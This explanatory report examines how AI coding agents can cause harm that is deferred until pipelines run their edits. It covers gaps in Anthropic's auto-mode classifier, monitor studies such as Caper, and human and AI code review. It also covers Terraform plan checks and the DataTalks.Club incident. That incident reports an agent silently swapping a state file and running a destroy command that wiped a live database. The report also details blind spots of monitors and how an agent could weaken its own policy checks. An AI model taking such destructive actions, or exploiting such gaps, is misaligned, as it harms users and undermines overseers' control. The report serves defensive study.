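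In the simulation, the text file stood for the live system, so any harm from these edits was immediate rather than deferred. In a real company, such an edit would usually have no effect until another program read the file. Ji and colleagues name infrastructure as code, configuration management and data pipelines as settings where file edits could become a way to make changes that no classifier reviews.

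Their 81% is not comparable with Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately placed authorised and unauthorised items close together, while Anthropic collected overeager actions from real sessions. They also tested one model on four artificial tasks, ran each prompt once, and measured auto mode as it was in April 2026.

Auto mode missed 94.4% of the unauthorised actions when a prompt named a single item, but 77.6% when it covered a wide range. Differences between the tasks explain part of this gap. Ji and colleagues suspect that the classifier reacts to the size of an operation and does not check whether the user authorised each item. It would need information about the environment to check this, and the design gives it little of that information.

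### Later revisions

Anthropic's later documentation narrows the exemption for edits and adds a check on what a change will do later. The September 2026 version of *Choose a permission mode* lists protected paths, which are files and folders for which auto mode sends writes to the classifier even inside the project. Users cannot approve these writes in advance with their own rules. In Manual mode the program asks the user about them, and in a mode meant for unattended runs with a fixed list of permitted tools, it refuses them.

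The list includes git's directory, editor settings, shell start-up files, the configuration of several hook managers and package managers, and most of the agent's own configuration. Many of these can affect what runs when someone opens a project, starts a terminal, makes a commit or installs a package, often before anyone has had a chance to read the change. Anthropic describes the aim more narrowly, as preventing accidental damage to the repository's state and Claude's configuration.

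The other addition applies when the agent commits or pushes. The classifier then checks whether the change, when it runs, would send secrets or sensitive data outside the repository or expose more than a deployment already does. This covers a workflow that passes a secret to a new destination, a setup script that reads stored secrets and sends them out, and a setting that makes a deployment publish more files. The check applies on every branch, whether or not the commit or push starts a pipeline. If the classifier blocks the change, the user has to name the effect it would have when it runs to clear the block, because permission to push is not enough.

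Before version 2.1.211 of Claude Code, the check applied only to pushes to the default branch. It looked for sensitive content, changes the agent had concealed or described wrongly, material from outside the repository, and attempts to avoid a review the user had requested. Under the newer rule, the classifier must predict how an executor will behave. It can also catch edits that ran without review, because they are tool calls that it can read when the agent commits.

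By late November 2026, Anthropic had kept both additions and made auto mode the default in the terminal and in Visual Studio Code on every plan. Its servers could now review actions themselves, and the program refused an action if the server returned no verdict. The classifier still did not check ordinary edits inside the project.

The revised rules let a monitor judge a file before it runs, but they work best when the danger is visible in the change itself. A workflow that passes a password to an unfamiliar address looks wrong whatever the state of the company's servers. The shop's deletion is harder to judge, because removing an unused database and removing a live one can look exactly alike. The check at commit covers leaks and exposure, not deletion. Another rule blocks the agent from applying a Terraform plan that destroys resources, but in the shop's case the pipeline applied the change.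 The classifier might still have flagged the change, since its general instructions include considering real effects, but it would have lacked the information to tell whether the database was live.

### The same command with different effects

The text of a command does not always show what it will do, so a monitor that reads only the command cannot always distinguish a safe action from a harmful one. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to delete old build files and compile a program again. The agent proposes the same short command in two projects. Each project's build file defines what the clean-up step deletes, and the step removes only generated files in one project but removes the source code and git history in the other.

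To measure this, they built 102 tasks in which an ordinary request led the agent to run a project tool that also deleted or overwrote a protected file. Every task had a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool. They compared several existing monitors with their own system, Caper, which handles each command as follows:

1. It saves a snapshot of the agent's isolated workspace, which has no network access.
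2. It runs the command there and records the effects, but holds back the output.
3. It gives a second model a short report of the files that changed, the secrets that the command read and the connections it attempted.
4. If that model approves, Caper keeps the result. Otherwise it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

| What judged the command | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked |
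|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode's classifier | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper's model, conversation only | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| Caper's model, with predicted effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| Caper's model, with observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

In one task, the user asked the agent to run a database migration, which changes how a database is organised. The project's migration command also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command because it was exactly what the user had requested. Caper's report showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and its model blocked the command. The agent then read the script, made a backup and ran only the migration.

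The row for predicted effects is the best evidence that reading the right files can be enough to raise suspicion. In that version, the model predicted the effects from the command and the files that the command referred to, without running it, and prevented slightly more harm than the version with observed effects. But the model also blocked about three in five harmless commands because the predictions left it unsure, and developers would have little use for a monitor that interrupted them so often.

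The 62.7% comes from an unusual setup of auto mode. Wu and colleagues ran its classifier on the same OpenAI model that Caper used, with GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent. They ran each task once, and they designed these tasks to hide the harm. In a broader set of 682 tasks, 19.7% ended in harm with no monitor, 14.8% with auto mode and 10.0% with Caper inside Claude Code.

The agent caused all this damage directly, by running the command in its own session. Caper checks only shell commands. Wu and colleagues reason that the call for a file edit shows the change, whereas a command can start code that does not appear in its text. If an agent writes harmful code and later runs it, Caper can observe the effect then, but not if a pipeline runs the code after the session has ended.

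Test-running a file when the agent writes it would help only partly. Wu and colleagues warn that a tool may behave differently later if its effects depend on time, chance or its environment. Deferred harm often depends on these. A sandbox copy of the shop's repository would contain the Terraform files and the workflow, but not the state file, the cloud credentials or the live database. So the test run might create one web server and delete nothing, as in the course exercise.

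### Facts that change before the run

A file can also be wrong because the facts behind it have changed. Rapoport (2026), in *When your coding agent acts on a fact that has already changed*, describes an experiment by Backslash Security. The company sells security products for coding agents that are meant to solve this kind of problem, so it has a commercial interest in the experiment.

Each run had two steps in one Claude Code session, with auto mode on and no person present. The agent first read a setting. The experimenters then changed the setting through an ordinary event, such as switching branches or editing a file, without telling the agent, and asked the agent for something that depended on it. They ran each case 12 times with each of two Claude models.

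| What changed | What the agent did with the old fact | Sonnet 5 | Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone turned on the login requirement | Wrote production settings with logins off | 10 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| The database moved to a new address | Wrote the old address into the code | 11 of 12 | 1 of 12 |
| Someone replaced a leaked access key | Wrote the old key into a deployment script | 0 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
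| A branch switch made production the target of a clean-up script | Ran the script on production | 10 of 12 | 5 of 12 |

The wipes did direct harm. Sonnet's were permanent, while Opus restored the data each time from a copy in git, which a real production database would not normally have. In the other three cases the agents wrote files that nothing ran, so they did no damage, but a pipeline that deployed the settings file would have opened the service to anyone. Matched runs without the change never produced a wrong value.

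A monitor would have had trouble catching the mistake in the settings file even if it had read every line. The text was valid, and turning logins off is normal during development. To catch the mistake, the monitor needed evidence that someone had just changed the original setting, which was in neither the user's messages nor the agent's tool calls. Auto mode's rules also don't send ordinary edits of this kind to the classifier.

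People who approve the clean-up script face a similar difficulty. Rapoport points out that they see the script's name, but not which database it will empty. In 7 of its 12 runs, Opus read the configuration again just before acting, found that it now pointed to production, and stopped. Rapoport recommends making this second check routine. It works when the agent is about to run something itself, but in deferred harm the agent may have finished long before the run begins, so the executor would have to check instead.

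Sonnet's result for the access key was zero because in 8 of 12 runs it wrote a script that looks up the key each time it runs, so the script cannot contain an outdated one. In the other four runs, it asked first and wrote no script. But the clean-up script also looked up its target when it ran, which is why the same file was safe on one branch and emptied production on another. Looking up values at run time protects against outdated facts, but the script's text then shows a monitor less of what it will do.

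The samples are small, and Rapoport says the rates vary between batches. The databases were text files with a few rows. The results show that current agents do carry old facts into new files under auto mode, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary work.

### Watching the executor

An agent's monitor can still catch a run that the agent starts. Besides blocking production deployments, Anthropic's rules bar the agent from merging a pull request that no person has approved, approving its own pull request, or posting a comment that orders an automated system to deploy or merge. These rules keep the agent from triggering a run, but they cannot apply when a colleague merges the change or a timer starts the run, because the agent makes no tool call for the monitor to judge.

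A company can put a separate check on the system that runs the file. It can limit what the pipeline's credentials permit, and GitHub can hold some workflows until a person approves the run. So although a monitor attached to the agent that wrote the file never sees the run, a monitor on the system that runs it can.

The agent's monitor has the user's request and the agent's earlier actions, so it can detect that a user who asked for a new web server did not ask for a deletion. A monitor on the pipeline can use the state file, the credentials and the current condition of the servers to detect that the deletion will remove a live database. But it may not have information about whether the owner wanted that, because a planned clean-up and a disastrous mistake would produce the same request to the cloud provider. The description in the pull request could explain the deletion, but the agent may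 have written that description too.

*Approval Laundering* (2026) distinguishes whether a monitor decided correctly from whether the action that reaches the tool is still the one it approved. Even a perfect classifier ensures only the first.

A check on the system that runs the file also has to cover every way the damage can happen. UniSuper received no warning because Google's warnings covered only deletions that customers had requested.

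## Reviewing the changed files

Many software teams have someone read a change after an agent has written it and before a pipeline runs it. That person reads the diff, a list of the lines that the change adds and removes, usually with a few unchanged lines around them. Diff review can catch deferred harm if three conditions hold:

1. The dangerous change is in the diff.
2. A reviewer reads it.
3. The reviewer can infer what it will do at run time.

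The reviewer also has to finish before the change triggers a run and be able to block the change. If a pipeline runs within a minute of the merge, a review comment posted an hour later is too late to stop it.

### Dangers outside the diff

A diff shows only the files that changed, so reviewers can't use it to find dangers that come from elsewhere. UniSuper's one-year term, for example, came from a default in Google's own tool. If a Terraform project loads a module from outside the repository without pinning its version, the module's owner can change the module without producing a diff in the project. Editing other files that an approved run reads can also change what the run does. In the XZ Utils case, part of the backdoor was in the published release but not in the repository.

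Omissions are also hard to review, because the reviewer has to know which lines should be there. If an agent declares a new database and leaves out the setting that protects it from deletion, every line in the diff may still be correct.

### A one-line permission change

An invented example shows how much a reviewer may need to know even when the dangerous line is in plain view. A supplier of kitchen equipment keeps its monthly sales reports in a cloud storage bucket. An employee asks for the whole sales team to have access, and a developer passes the request to an agent, which changes one line of a Terraform file:

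```
- viewers = "sales-leads"
+ viewers = "sales"
```

According to the pull request's description, the sales team needs to read the monthly reports, which matches the employee's request. The diff contains only the new value, which is valid, and a colleague approves the pull request within a minute.

But the "sales" group also includes 200 outside resellers, and since the spring another job has been saving customers' bank details in the same bucket. When the pipeline applies the change, every reseller gains access to those details. The company has to warn its customers even if no reseller opens a file, and restoring the old line would not change that.

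The colleague did read the line that mattered. To predict its effect, they needed four more facts:

| What the reviewer must know | Where the answer is |
|---|---|
| Who belongs to the "sales" group | The company's staff directory |
| What the bucket holds | The bucket itself |
| Whether access covers the whole bucket or only the reports | The Terraform module that uses this value |
| When the change takes effect | The workflow file |

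A careful reviewer can open the module and the workflow, because both are in the repository. The group's member list and the bucket's contents are stored elsewhere, and the reviewer may not have permission to see them. Someone who manages the reseller accounts would probably have questioned the word "sales", so the outcome depends partly on which colleague is asked to review the change.

### Who reads agents' pull requests

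Public records suggest that many agents' changes get little human attention after the pull request opens. According to *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026), 50.2% of agents' pull requests receive no review comments, compared with 37.9% of people's. In an average project, 34.5% of agents' pull requests and 30.5% of people's merge without any human review. When a person reviews an agent's work, the reviewer is more often the person who submitted it, so the review is less independent.

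Quick merges also leave little time for review. *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026) examined a curated set of agents' pull requests and found that 57.7% of those that merged did so within six minutes of opening. Those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours to merge. A reviewer can read a few lines in six minutes, but can hardly check who belongs to a group or what a bucket holds. Some of the quick merges were automatic, and the records don't show which.

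In many projects, another model now does the reviewing. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compared pull requests from agents and people in the same repositories. About 71% of the agents' pull requests had a recorded review, a slightly higher share than for people's. AI tools were the only reviewers for 57.6% of the agents' reviewed pull requests, and people were the only reviewers for 8.1%. For people's reviewed pull requests, the shares were 52.9% and 25.2%. About a quarter of the human comments on agents' work were instructions to an agent, such as a request to fix something.

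*Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) looked for signs that people had influenced agents' changes before accepting them. In 288 of 364 merged pull requests (79.1%), there was no visible exchange of feedback and no reviewer had added a commit. People had visibly stepped in on 29 of 49 pull requests from GitHub's Copilot but on only 1 of 167 from OpenAI's Codex. Codex users may have corrected the work before opening the pull request, which would have left no trace on GitHub.

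All these figures may miss reviews that left no record, because a developer can read every line in an editor, ask the agent for corrections and then merge without a comment. The records are therefore better evidence that independent review is often missing than that nobody read the code. The figures also cover software in general, where a bad line may do nothing until someone releases a new version.

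### Infrastructure pull requests

The largest study of infrastructure files is by Barrak and colleagues, who analysed 349,156 pull requests from 49,241 public repositories, opened between January 2025 and May 2026. Most changed Terraform files. The study sorted the pull requests into four groups:

- **Disclosed agents:** an agent's own account opened the pull request, or its metadata carried an agent's signature.
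- **Silent agents:** a developer or bot opened it without such a signature, but at least one commit contained an agent's trace, such as a line crediting the agent as co-author.
- **Automation bots:** the account was one that GitHub classes as a bot, and the commits had no agent traces. These are mostly older tools that propose newer versions of packages.
- **Humans:** everything else.

This method counts an agent that leaves no trace as a human, so its count of silent agents is a minimum. Even so, agents' pull requests grew from fewer than 100 a month before May 2025 to 8,057 in May 2026.

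| Group | Pull requests | Median size | Merged | Difference from humans in the same repository |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 199,343 | 71 lines in 4 files | 78.9% | – |
| Automation bots | 111,192 | 26 lines in 1 file | 51.8% | −29.9 points |
| Silent agents | 27,842 | 302 lines in 8 files | 87.4% | −4.0 points |
| Disclosed agents | 10,779 | 247 lines in 7 files | 76.3% | −10.4 points |

Agents' pull requests are about four times as large as people's. A reviewer who spends the same time on every pull request therefore spends about a quarter as long on each line of an agent's.

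Silent agents' pull requests have the highest merge rate overall, but within a given repository, maintainers merge them less often than humans' pull requests. The overall rate is high because developers tend to use these agents in projects that accept most changes. In repositories with silent-agent pull requests, maintainers merge 86.2% of humans' pull requests, compared with 75.6% elsewhere. The comparison within repositories also adjusts for size, tool and month.

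Pull requests from disclosed agents are merged less often than those from undisclosed agents, and the type of change doesn't explain the difference. In a smaller sample that limited the influence of very active repositories, disclosed agents' pull requests were 8.4 percentage points less likely to be merged than people's, with or without an adjustment for type of change. Maintainers may review work more closely when it carries an agent's name. Barrak and colleagues also suggest that disclosed agents may work with less supervision from developers, which would make their changes worse.

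Merge rates are a poor measure of whether reviewers catch danger, because a pull request can close for many reasons. More than half of the refused pull requests from silent agents, and three quarters of those from disclosed agents, had no stated reason. Maintainers explicitly rejected only a few percent in each group. Two of the researchers read 60 refused agent pull requests and found that only six had drawn objections to the approach or failed checks before they were closed. Those 60 came from the types of change that maintainers accept less often from agents, so they aren't typical of all refusals.

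### Broadened permissions and possible destruction

Barrak and colleagues also estimated how often each group proposes the kinds of changes that could cause serious deferred harm. OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna read the diffs and labelled those that gave someone or something more access. It separately labelled changes that would destroy or replace a resource holding data, or that could do so without any sign that the author meant to. As a check, a second company's model labelled the same changes, and human coders used samples to correct the estimates.

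| Share of pull requests | Humans | Silent agents | Disclosed agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broaden permissions | 9.8% | 14.2% | 9.5% |
| Destroy or may destroy stored data | 8.5% | 4.5% | 1.6% |

The permissions label was accurate enough in validation to use, but chance or labelling errors could still explain the gap between silent agents and humans. The figures on destruction are weaker. Barrak and colleagues call that label tentative because the human-coded validation sample contained only three destructive changes. The figure for disclosed agents may also be low partly because more of their pull requests create new infrastructure (34.0%, compared with 21.4% of people's), which has no data to lose.

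The type of change is a more useful guide for a reviewer. When agents added resources to an existing module, 24.1% of their pull requests broadened permissions. Roughly a quarter of their migrations and removals might destroy stored data, though that figure depends on the tentative label. Barrak and colleagues recommend targeted checks for these types of change and for changes that create new infrastructure.

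Within the same repository, maintainers merged silent agents' permission changes 1.6 percentage points less often than people's (95% confidence interval from 3.5 points less to 0.3 points more). The similar rates could mean that the changes were equally sound or that reviewers were equally quick to approve them.

The study matched each agent's Terraform pull request with one that a person opened in the same repository within 90 days of it. The main analysis used the 2,645 pairs in which both pull requests changed configurations for Amazon's cloud. A program searched for six sustainability smells, which are signs of possible waste such as oversized machines or logs kept too long. Agents introduced at least one smell in 10.4% of their pull requests, and people did in 10.3%. The odds ratio was 1.02, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.83 to 1.25, so any real difference is probably modest.

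This comparison measured sustainability problems, not security. A configuration could pass all six checks and still expose a private database to the internet. The most common smell, Terraform state without shared storage, comes closest to deferred harm because it can lead to conflicting changes. It appeared in 7.7% of agents' pull requests and 7.6% of people's. A smell isn't always a mistake. Of the 114 smells that the researchers confirmed by hand, 28 came with a reason, such as a law or policy that required a year of logs.

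*Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) compared the security of ordinary code in 37,623 pull requests from five agents with a matched human baseline. The odds that code contained a security smell were 37% lower for agents, mainly because they wrote fewer passwords into the code and used fewer commands that execute text as code. This result counts against a general assumption that agents write less secure code than people. However, the pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and passwords in application code are a different problem from an overly broad permission.

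### What people catch

People often accept an agent's code without noticing its security problems. In *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), researchers observed 14 participants, each in one coding session with an AI assistant. Only two caught security problems that the task hadn't mentioned. One noticed immediately that a page for editing profiles would let any user change anyone else's profile. The other asked the assistant whether it had further security concerns, and it raised one that the participant hadn't considered. The remaining 12 either didn't review for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws.

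In *Coding With "Enemy"*, a controlled study of more than 100 developers who each worked with a coding agent for about five hours, 94% failed to detect the agent's sabotage.

Both results concern people checking work they had commissioned. Someone who has spent hours on a task with an agent may want it finished, and may understand less of it than expected. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that students could complete tasks with a coding agent without understanding the code. An independent colleague reviewing the pull request has less reason to trust the agent but also knows less about the task at the start, so these studies don't give a detection rate for such reviewers.

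### What AI reviewers catch

AI reviewers have improved quickly. In September 2025, *GitHub's Copilot Code Review* (Amro and Alalfi, 2025) found that Copilot's review feature often missed critical vulnerabilities and mostly commented on style and typing errors. A year later, *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) tested newer reviewers on 1,800 tasks from 100 repositories, using human-verified bugs. The best reviewer, which ran Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64.2% of those they had found only afterwards. A bug counted as caught only if the reviewer identified it in its top five comments.

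The second figure matters more for deferred harm, since those bugs had already got past human reviewers. Finding nearly two thirds of them suggests that an AI reviewer would help even a team that reviews carefully. But the score dropped for larger and more varied pull requests, and agents' infrastructure changes tend to be large and varied. Some reviewers also trusted misleading descriptions or comments, or failed to consider how the rest of the repository behaved. In the kitchen supplier's case, a reviewer that trusted the description would see that the new line matched it and approve the line.

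A harder or stricter test gives a much lower figure. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) contains 584 review tasks built from known defects that were traced back to the pull requests that introduced them. The strongest system evaluated detected about a third of the defects, and Google's commercial Gemini Code Assist detected 8.1%. The two tests used different defects and scoring methods, so we can't tell from the gap which figure is closer to the truth. Both tests measured detection of general software bugs, not whether a reviewer can predict what a pipeline will do with a permission or a deleted line.

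A detection rate means little without a false alarm rate. In *Broken by Default* (2026), models reviewed 89 pieces of their own code that a mathematical tool had proved vulnerable, and they flagged 70 (78.7%). Since every sample was vulnerable, a model that called all code unsafe would have scored 100%.

*Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs*, by Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues, describes Datadog's own AI reviewer. Datadog sells monitoring and security software. The reviewer reads the diff of every pull request at the company, along with details such as its author, and classifies the change as harmless or malicious. Early prototypes wrongly flagged more than 10% of harmless changes. After six months of work on the instructions and test data, the rate was 0.03%. Datadog handles nearly 10,000 pull requests a week, so this is a drop from about a thousand false alarms a week to about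 three.

Datadog reports a balanced accuracy above 93.5%, which is the average of the share of malicious changes caught and the share of harmless changes passed. If almost all harmless changes passed, the system must have caught at least 87% of the malicious ones. It also caught every malicious commit in a collection of known attacks on npm packages. These are Datadog's own figures for a product it offers customers, and the curated test set held only hundreds of pull requests. That is too few to measure a false-alarm rate of three in 10,000, so that figure presumably comes from the months the system spent running on Datadog's own code. Datadog has since said that the system caught both real attacks and penetration tests, in which hired testers imitate attackers.

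The design is better suited to catching malicious changes than accidental ones, because it judges what the author seems to intend. An agent that mistakenly deletes a live database or picks the wrong group has no bad intention to detect. The system also starts with pull requests that have already merged, and alerts security engineers, who investigate. That may be early enough for code that the company releases days later, but a pipeline that deploys on every merge could finish running before an engineer opens the alert.

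*The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that AI reviewers should replace human ones. It concedes that a model may silently approve a change where an unsure person would speak up, and that a model reviewing code written by another model from its family may share that model's blind spots. It proposes that several reviewers, possibly based on different models, agree before anyone merges a change, with specialised models for security. This could reduce blind spots that come from training, but it would not help with missing facts. If all the reviewers can read only the repository, for example, none of them can check the staff directory.

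### Amazon's disputed review rule

In March 2026, the press reported that Amazon had a new rule about who must approve AI-assisted changes, but the company says there is no such rule. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that four serious incidents had hit Amazon's shopping site in one week, and that one of them stopped customers from checking out for six hours. The *Financial Times* then reported on an internal email from Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of the site's infrastructure. According to a summary of that report in *'Proceed with caution'* (Rogelberg, 2026), junior and mid-level engineers would need more senior engineers to sign off their AI-assisted changes.

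CNBC obtained an internal note in which Treadwell wrote that Amazon would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most critical parts of its shopping site. The *Financial Times* reported that an internal document for the meeting originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the reference was gone before the meeting.

Amazon disputes much of this. It says in a statement that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, none involved AI-written code, and reports of new approval requirements are false. In the incident that involved an AI tool, an engineer followed bad advice that the tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blames its own systems for letting the engineer's error spread further than it should have. The statement doesn't address the "controlled friction" that CNBC reported, so Amazon may have slowed some changes without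 requiring a senior engineer's approval.

If Amazon's account is right, the wiki incident isn't deferred harm as defined here, because the agent gave advice and the engineer acted on it. It still shows a limit of reading diffs, because a wrong instruction from an old page can produce an ordinary line, much like the outdated settings in Rapoport's experiment. A senior engineer might have recognised the advice as out of date, which is the best argument for the rule that the *Financial Times* described. However, the rule would give most of the reviewing to the people who know the most.

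Amazon also denied that its AI tools were linked to an earlier disruption to one of its cloud services in December 2025. GeekWire quotes the company as saying that the cause was "a misconfigured role", which could happen with any developer tool or a manual change.

### Time and attention

Diff review is easy to adopt because most teams already use pull requests and reviewers need no special software. It also takes place before the harm. A person who has to approve a command keeps the agent waiting and so has an incentive to answer quickly, whereas a pull request can wait until tomorrow while the agent does something else. The delay before another system runs the file hides the harm from the agent's monitor, but it also gives a reviewer time to look up a group or ask a colleague.

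Reviewers have time to catch a harmful file only if nothing runs before the review. By default, when GitHub's Copilot cloud agent pushes changes to a pull request, workflows don't run until a person approves them. GitHub advises that person to be especially alert to changes in workflow files. An administrator can turn off the approval requirement, but GitHub warns that unreviewed code could then gain write access to the repository or access to its secrets. The requirement doesn't cover files that run on a developer's own machine, such as git hooks and editor tasks.

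The greater difficulty is the number of changes. At ten minutes each, reviewing 10,000 pull requests a week would take about 1,670 hours, or the full-time work of about 42 people. Lamb and colleagues say the number of changes at Datadog can overwhelm even dedicated reviewers, and that long-winded AI-written code makes this worse. Reviewers may also grow less careful by their fortieth pull request of the day, as Anthropic's 1,053 testers did with permission prompts.

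Giving every line equal attention is therefore a poor use of reviewers' time. An AI reviewer with few false alarms can read everything, while people concentrate on workflow files, wider permissions, and removals or migrations of stored data. A team can also ask agents for smaller pull requests, which AI reviewers handle better. The kitchen supplier's one-line change widens a permission, so a person would review it, but they would still have to open the staff directory to find the resellers.

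## Analysing a change before it is applied

Plan-time analysis means checking Terraform's computed plan, or the configuration itself, before Terraform changes anything. The plan can show some facts that a diff leaves out, because Terraform computes it from the state file and the live cloud account as well as the configuration. In the online shop's case, the plan would have listed the database's deletion.

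### How Terraform chooses each action

Once Terraform has brought its state up to date, it compares the state with the configuration, one resource at a time. HashiCorp's *lifecycle reference* lists the rules that decide what happens to each:

| In the configuration | In the state file | Planned action |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Create |
| No | Yes | Destroy |
| Yes, with a changed setting | Yes | Update the existing object |
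| Yes, with a changed setting that the provider cannot update | Yes | Destroy the object and create a new one |

Replacement is the easiest of these changes to overlook in a diff, because the resource appears in the file both before and after the edit. In HashiCorp's tutorial *Create a Terraform plan*, changing one input forces Terraform to replace a randomly generated name, and the plan's summary reads "1 to add, 0 to change, 1 to destroy." Losing the old name does no harm, but if the resource were a database, the new one would be empty.

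Terraform can convert a saved plan to JSON, a structured text format that other programs can read. According to HashiCorp's *JSON Output Format Overview*, the result includes the earlier state, the configuration and an entry for each resource. Each entry gives the resource's type, the planned actions, and its settings before and after. Some entries also include a reason for the actions; the entry for the shop's database, for example, would have a code meaning that Terraform found no configuration for it.

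### A plan with a hidden deletion

Suppose the shop asks an agent to add a second web server and tidy up the configuration. The agent declares the new server, gives the existing one more memory, turns on encryption for the orders database and removes an unused image store. Suppose also that the cloud provider can encrypt a database only when creating it.

| Resource | Planned action | Add | Change | Destroy |
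|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second web server | Create | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First web server | Update | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Database of orders | Destroy, then create | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Image store | Destroy | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The encryption setting looks like an improvement in the diff. The summary, "2 to add, 1 to change, 2 to destroy", gives a better warning, but a reviewer who expects the image store to be deleted may not ask about the other deletion.

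A policy check is a program that applies a team's rules to every plan. A rule against deleting databases takes three steps:

1. Take each entry in the plan's list of resource changes.
2. Skip it unless the resource is a database.
3. Reject the plan if the entry's actions include a deletion.

The database's entry contains both a deletion and a creation, so the check rejects the plan, no matter who wrote the change or how convincing the pull request's description is. But it would also reject a deletion that the shop wanted, so someone has to be able to make exceptions.

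Other rules score a plan as a whole. Open Policy Agent's *Terraform*, a tutorial for a widely used policy tool, assigns points to each action. Creating a server adds 1 point and deleting one adds 10. Creating an auto-scaling group, a set of servers that grows and shrinks with demand, adds 10 points and deleting one adds 100. The sample policy accepts a plan if it scores below 30 and does not change access permissions. A plan to create one group and one server scores 11 and passes, while a plan to create three groups and one server scores 31 and fails. Teams can use such a score to approve routine changes automatically, so reviewers have more time for other changes.

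The tutorial assigns points to only those two types of resource, which is enough for teaching. Deleting a database would add nothing to the score, so a team that copied the weights unchanged would have a policy check that runs but does not protect its data.

### Who can override a rule

A failed check doesn't always stop a run. HCP Terraform, HashiCorp's hosted service, lets a team make each rule advisory or mandatory, as HashiCorp's *Manage policies and policy sets in HCP Terraform* explains. If a plan breaks an advisory rule, the service reports the failure and continues the run. If it breaks a mandatory rule, the run stops, but users with the right permission can often override the failure. Administrators can allow overrides even at the strictest enforcement level. An agent using the account of someone with that permission could therefore override the failure too.

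Teams can keep their rules in a repository, and the service uses each new version as soon as someone pushes it. If the agent can push to that repository, it can weaken the check on its own changes, so the rules should be stored somewhere the agent cannot write.

Terraform also has a setting, prevent_destroy, that goes in a resource's configuration and makes Terraform reject any plan that would destroy that resource. It would have stopped the replacement of the shop's database in the worked plan. However, HashiCorp warns that the setting has no effect once someone removes the resource's configuration, because Terraform does not copy the setting into the state file. An agent that deletes all the lines declaring the database therefore also removes its protection. A policy check stored elsewhere would still apply.

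### Scanning the source text

A source scanner checks configuration files for known bad patterns, such as storage without encryption. It needs neither the state file nor cloud credentials, so it can run seconds after an agent saves a file. But the configuration files don't record which resources exist, so once the agent has removed the lines that declare the shop's database, the scanner may find nothing wrong with the lines that remain.

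| Change | Source scan | Plan check |
|---|---|---|
| New storage bucket without encryption | Can flag the missing setting | Can flag the missing setting |
| Deleted lines for the shop's database | Has no lines to examine | Can flag a database deletion |
| Wider access at the kitchen supplier | Can flag the new group name | Can also identify the resources affected |

The kitchen supplier's case is hard for both. The plan would list the resources inside the module, so a reviewer could tell whether the new permission covers the whole bucket or only the sales reports. It would not show who belongs to the "sales" group or what else the bucket holds. A rule that sends every change that widens permissions to a person for review would at least bring this one to someone who might know those things.

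### How DataTalks.Club lost its database

On the night of February 26, 2026, an AI agent used Terraform to delete the live systems of DataTalks.Club, which runs free online courses. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More for AWS*, the club's founder, Grigorev, takes the blame and describes how it happened.

Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a second website to Amazon's cloud. The agent advised him to keep the new site separate from the course platform. He put both in one Terraform setup anyway, to share a private network and save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

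At about 10 p.m. Grigorev let the agent run Terraform's plan and apply commands. He had recently changed computers, and the state file was still on the old one, though he thought he kept it in shared storage. Without it, Terraform treated every resource in the configuration as missing and planned to create them all. He later recalled in Rootly's interview *Hey Claude, where's my database?* that the plan listed about a hundred resources, when he had expected five or six. He had switched off the agent's permission checks, so Terraform was already creating the resources as he took in the number. He stopped the run partway, but by then it had created some duplicates alongside the live systems.

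Grigorev told the agent to find the duplicates and delete only those, using Amazon's command-line tool. While it worked, he fetched an archive of the old Terraform folder, including the state file, from his other computer and pointed the agent to it so that it could compare the two sets of resources. The agent unpacked the archive and, without Grigorev noticing, replaced the current state file with the old one.

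The agent then reported that it could not finish the clean-up that way and would run Terraform's destroy command instead. It reasoned that this would be cleaner because Terraform had created the resources. Grigorev thought this sounded logical and let it continue. But the state file now described the live course platform, so at about 11 p.m. Terraform destroyed the platform's database, private network, application cluster and load balancers.

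The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Amazon's automatic snapshots had disappeared too. Around midnight Grigorev upgraded his support plan, which added about 10% to his cloud bill, and Amazon's staff found a snapshot that he could not see from his account. They took 24 hours to restore it. He rebuilt the database from the snapshot and found 1,943,200 rows in one table of course answers.

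Grigorev had begun adding safeguards while he waited:

- He keeps backups that Terraform does not manage, including copies in separate storage that retains earlier versions of deleted files.
- Every night, a job restores the latest backup to a new database and runs a query to confirm that it works.
- He turned on deletion protection in both the Terraform configuration and Amazon's cloud.
- He moved the state file to shared storage.
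- The agent may no longer run Terraform or write files. Grigorev reads each plan and runs the commands himself.

Rootly reports that he later gave the new site its own Terraform project but kept everything in one cloud account because he works alone and didn't want the extra upkeep.

### What a plan check would have caught

The harm was direct, but the state file determined what the destroy command would delete. The command removed the course platform because it used the old state file, whereas the same command would have removed the duplicates Terraform had just created if it had used the state file from the interrupted run. If the agent had left the old state file in place and a pipeline had run the command the next morning, the harm would have been deferred.

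A rule against deleting databases would have allowed the plan that started the trouble, because that plan only created resources. A limit on the number of new resources would have stopped it. At one point per creation, a hundred resources would score far above the tutorial's threshold of 30. Grigorev also spotted the problem himself from the length of the list, so a pause for his approval before Terraform applied the plan would have been enough.

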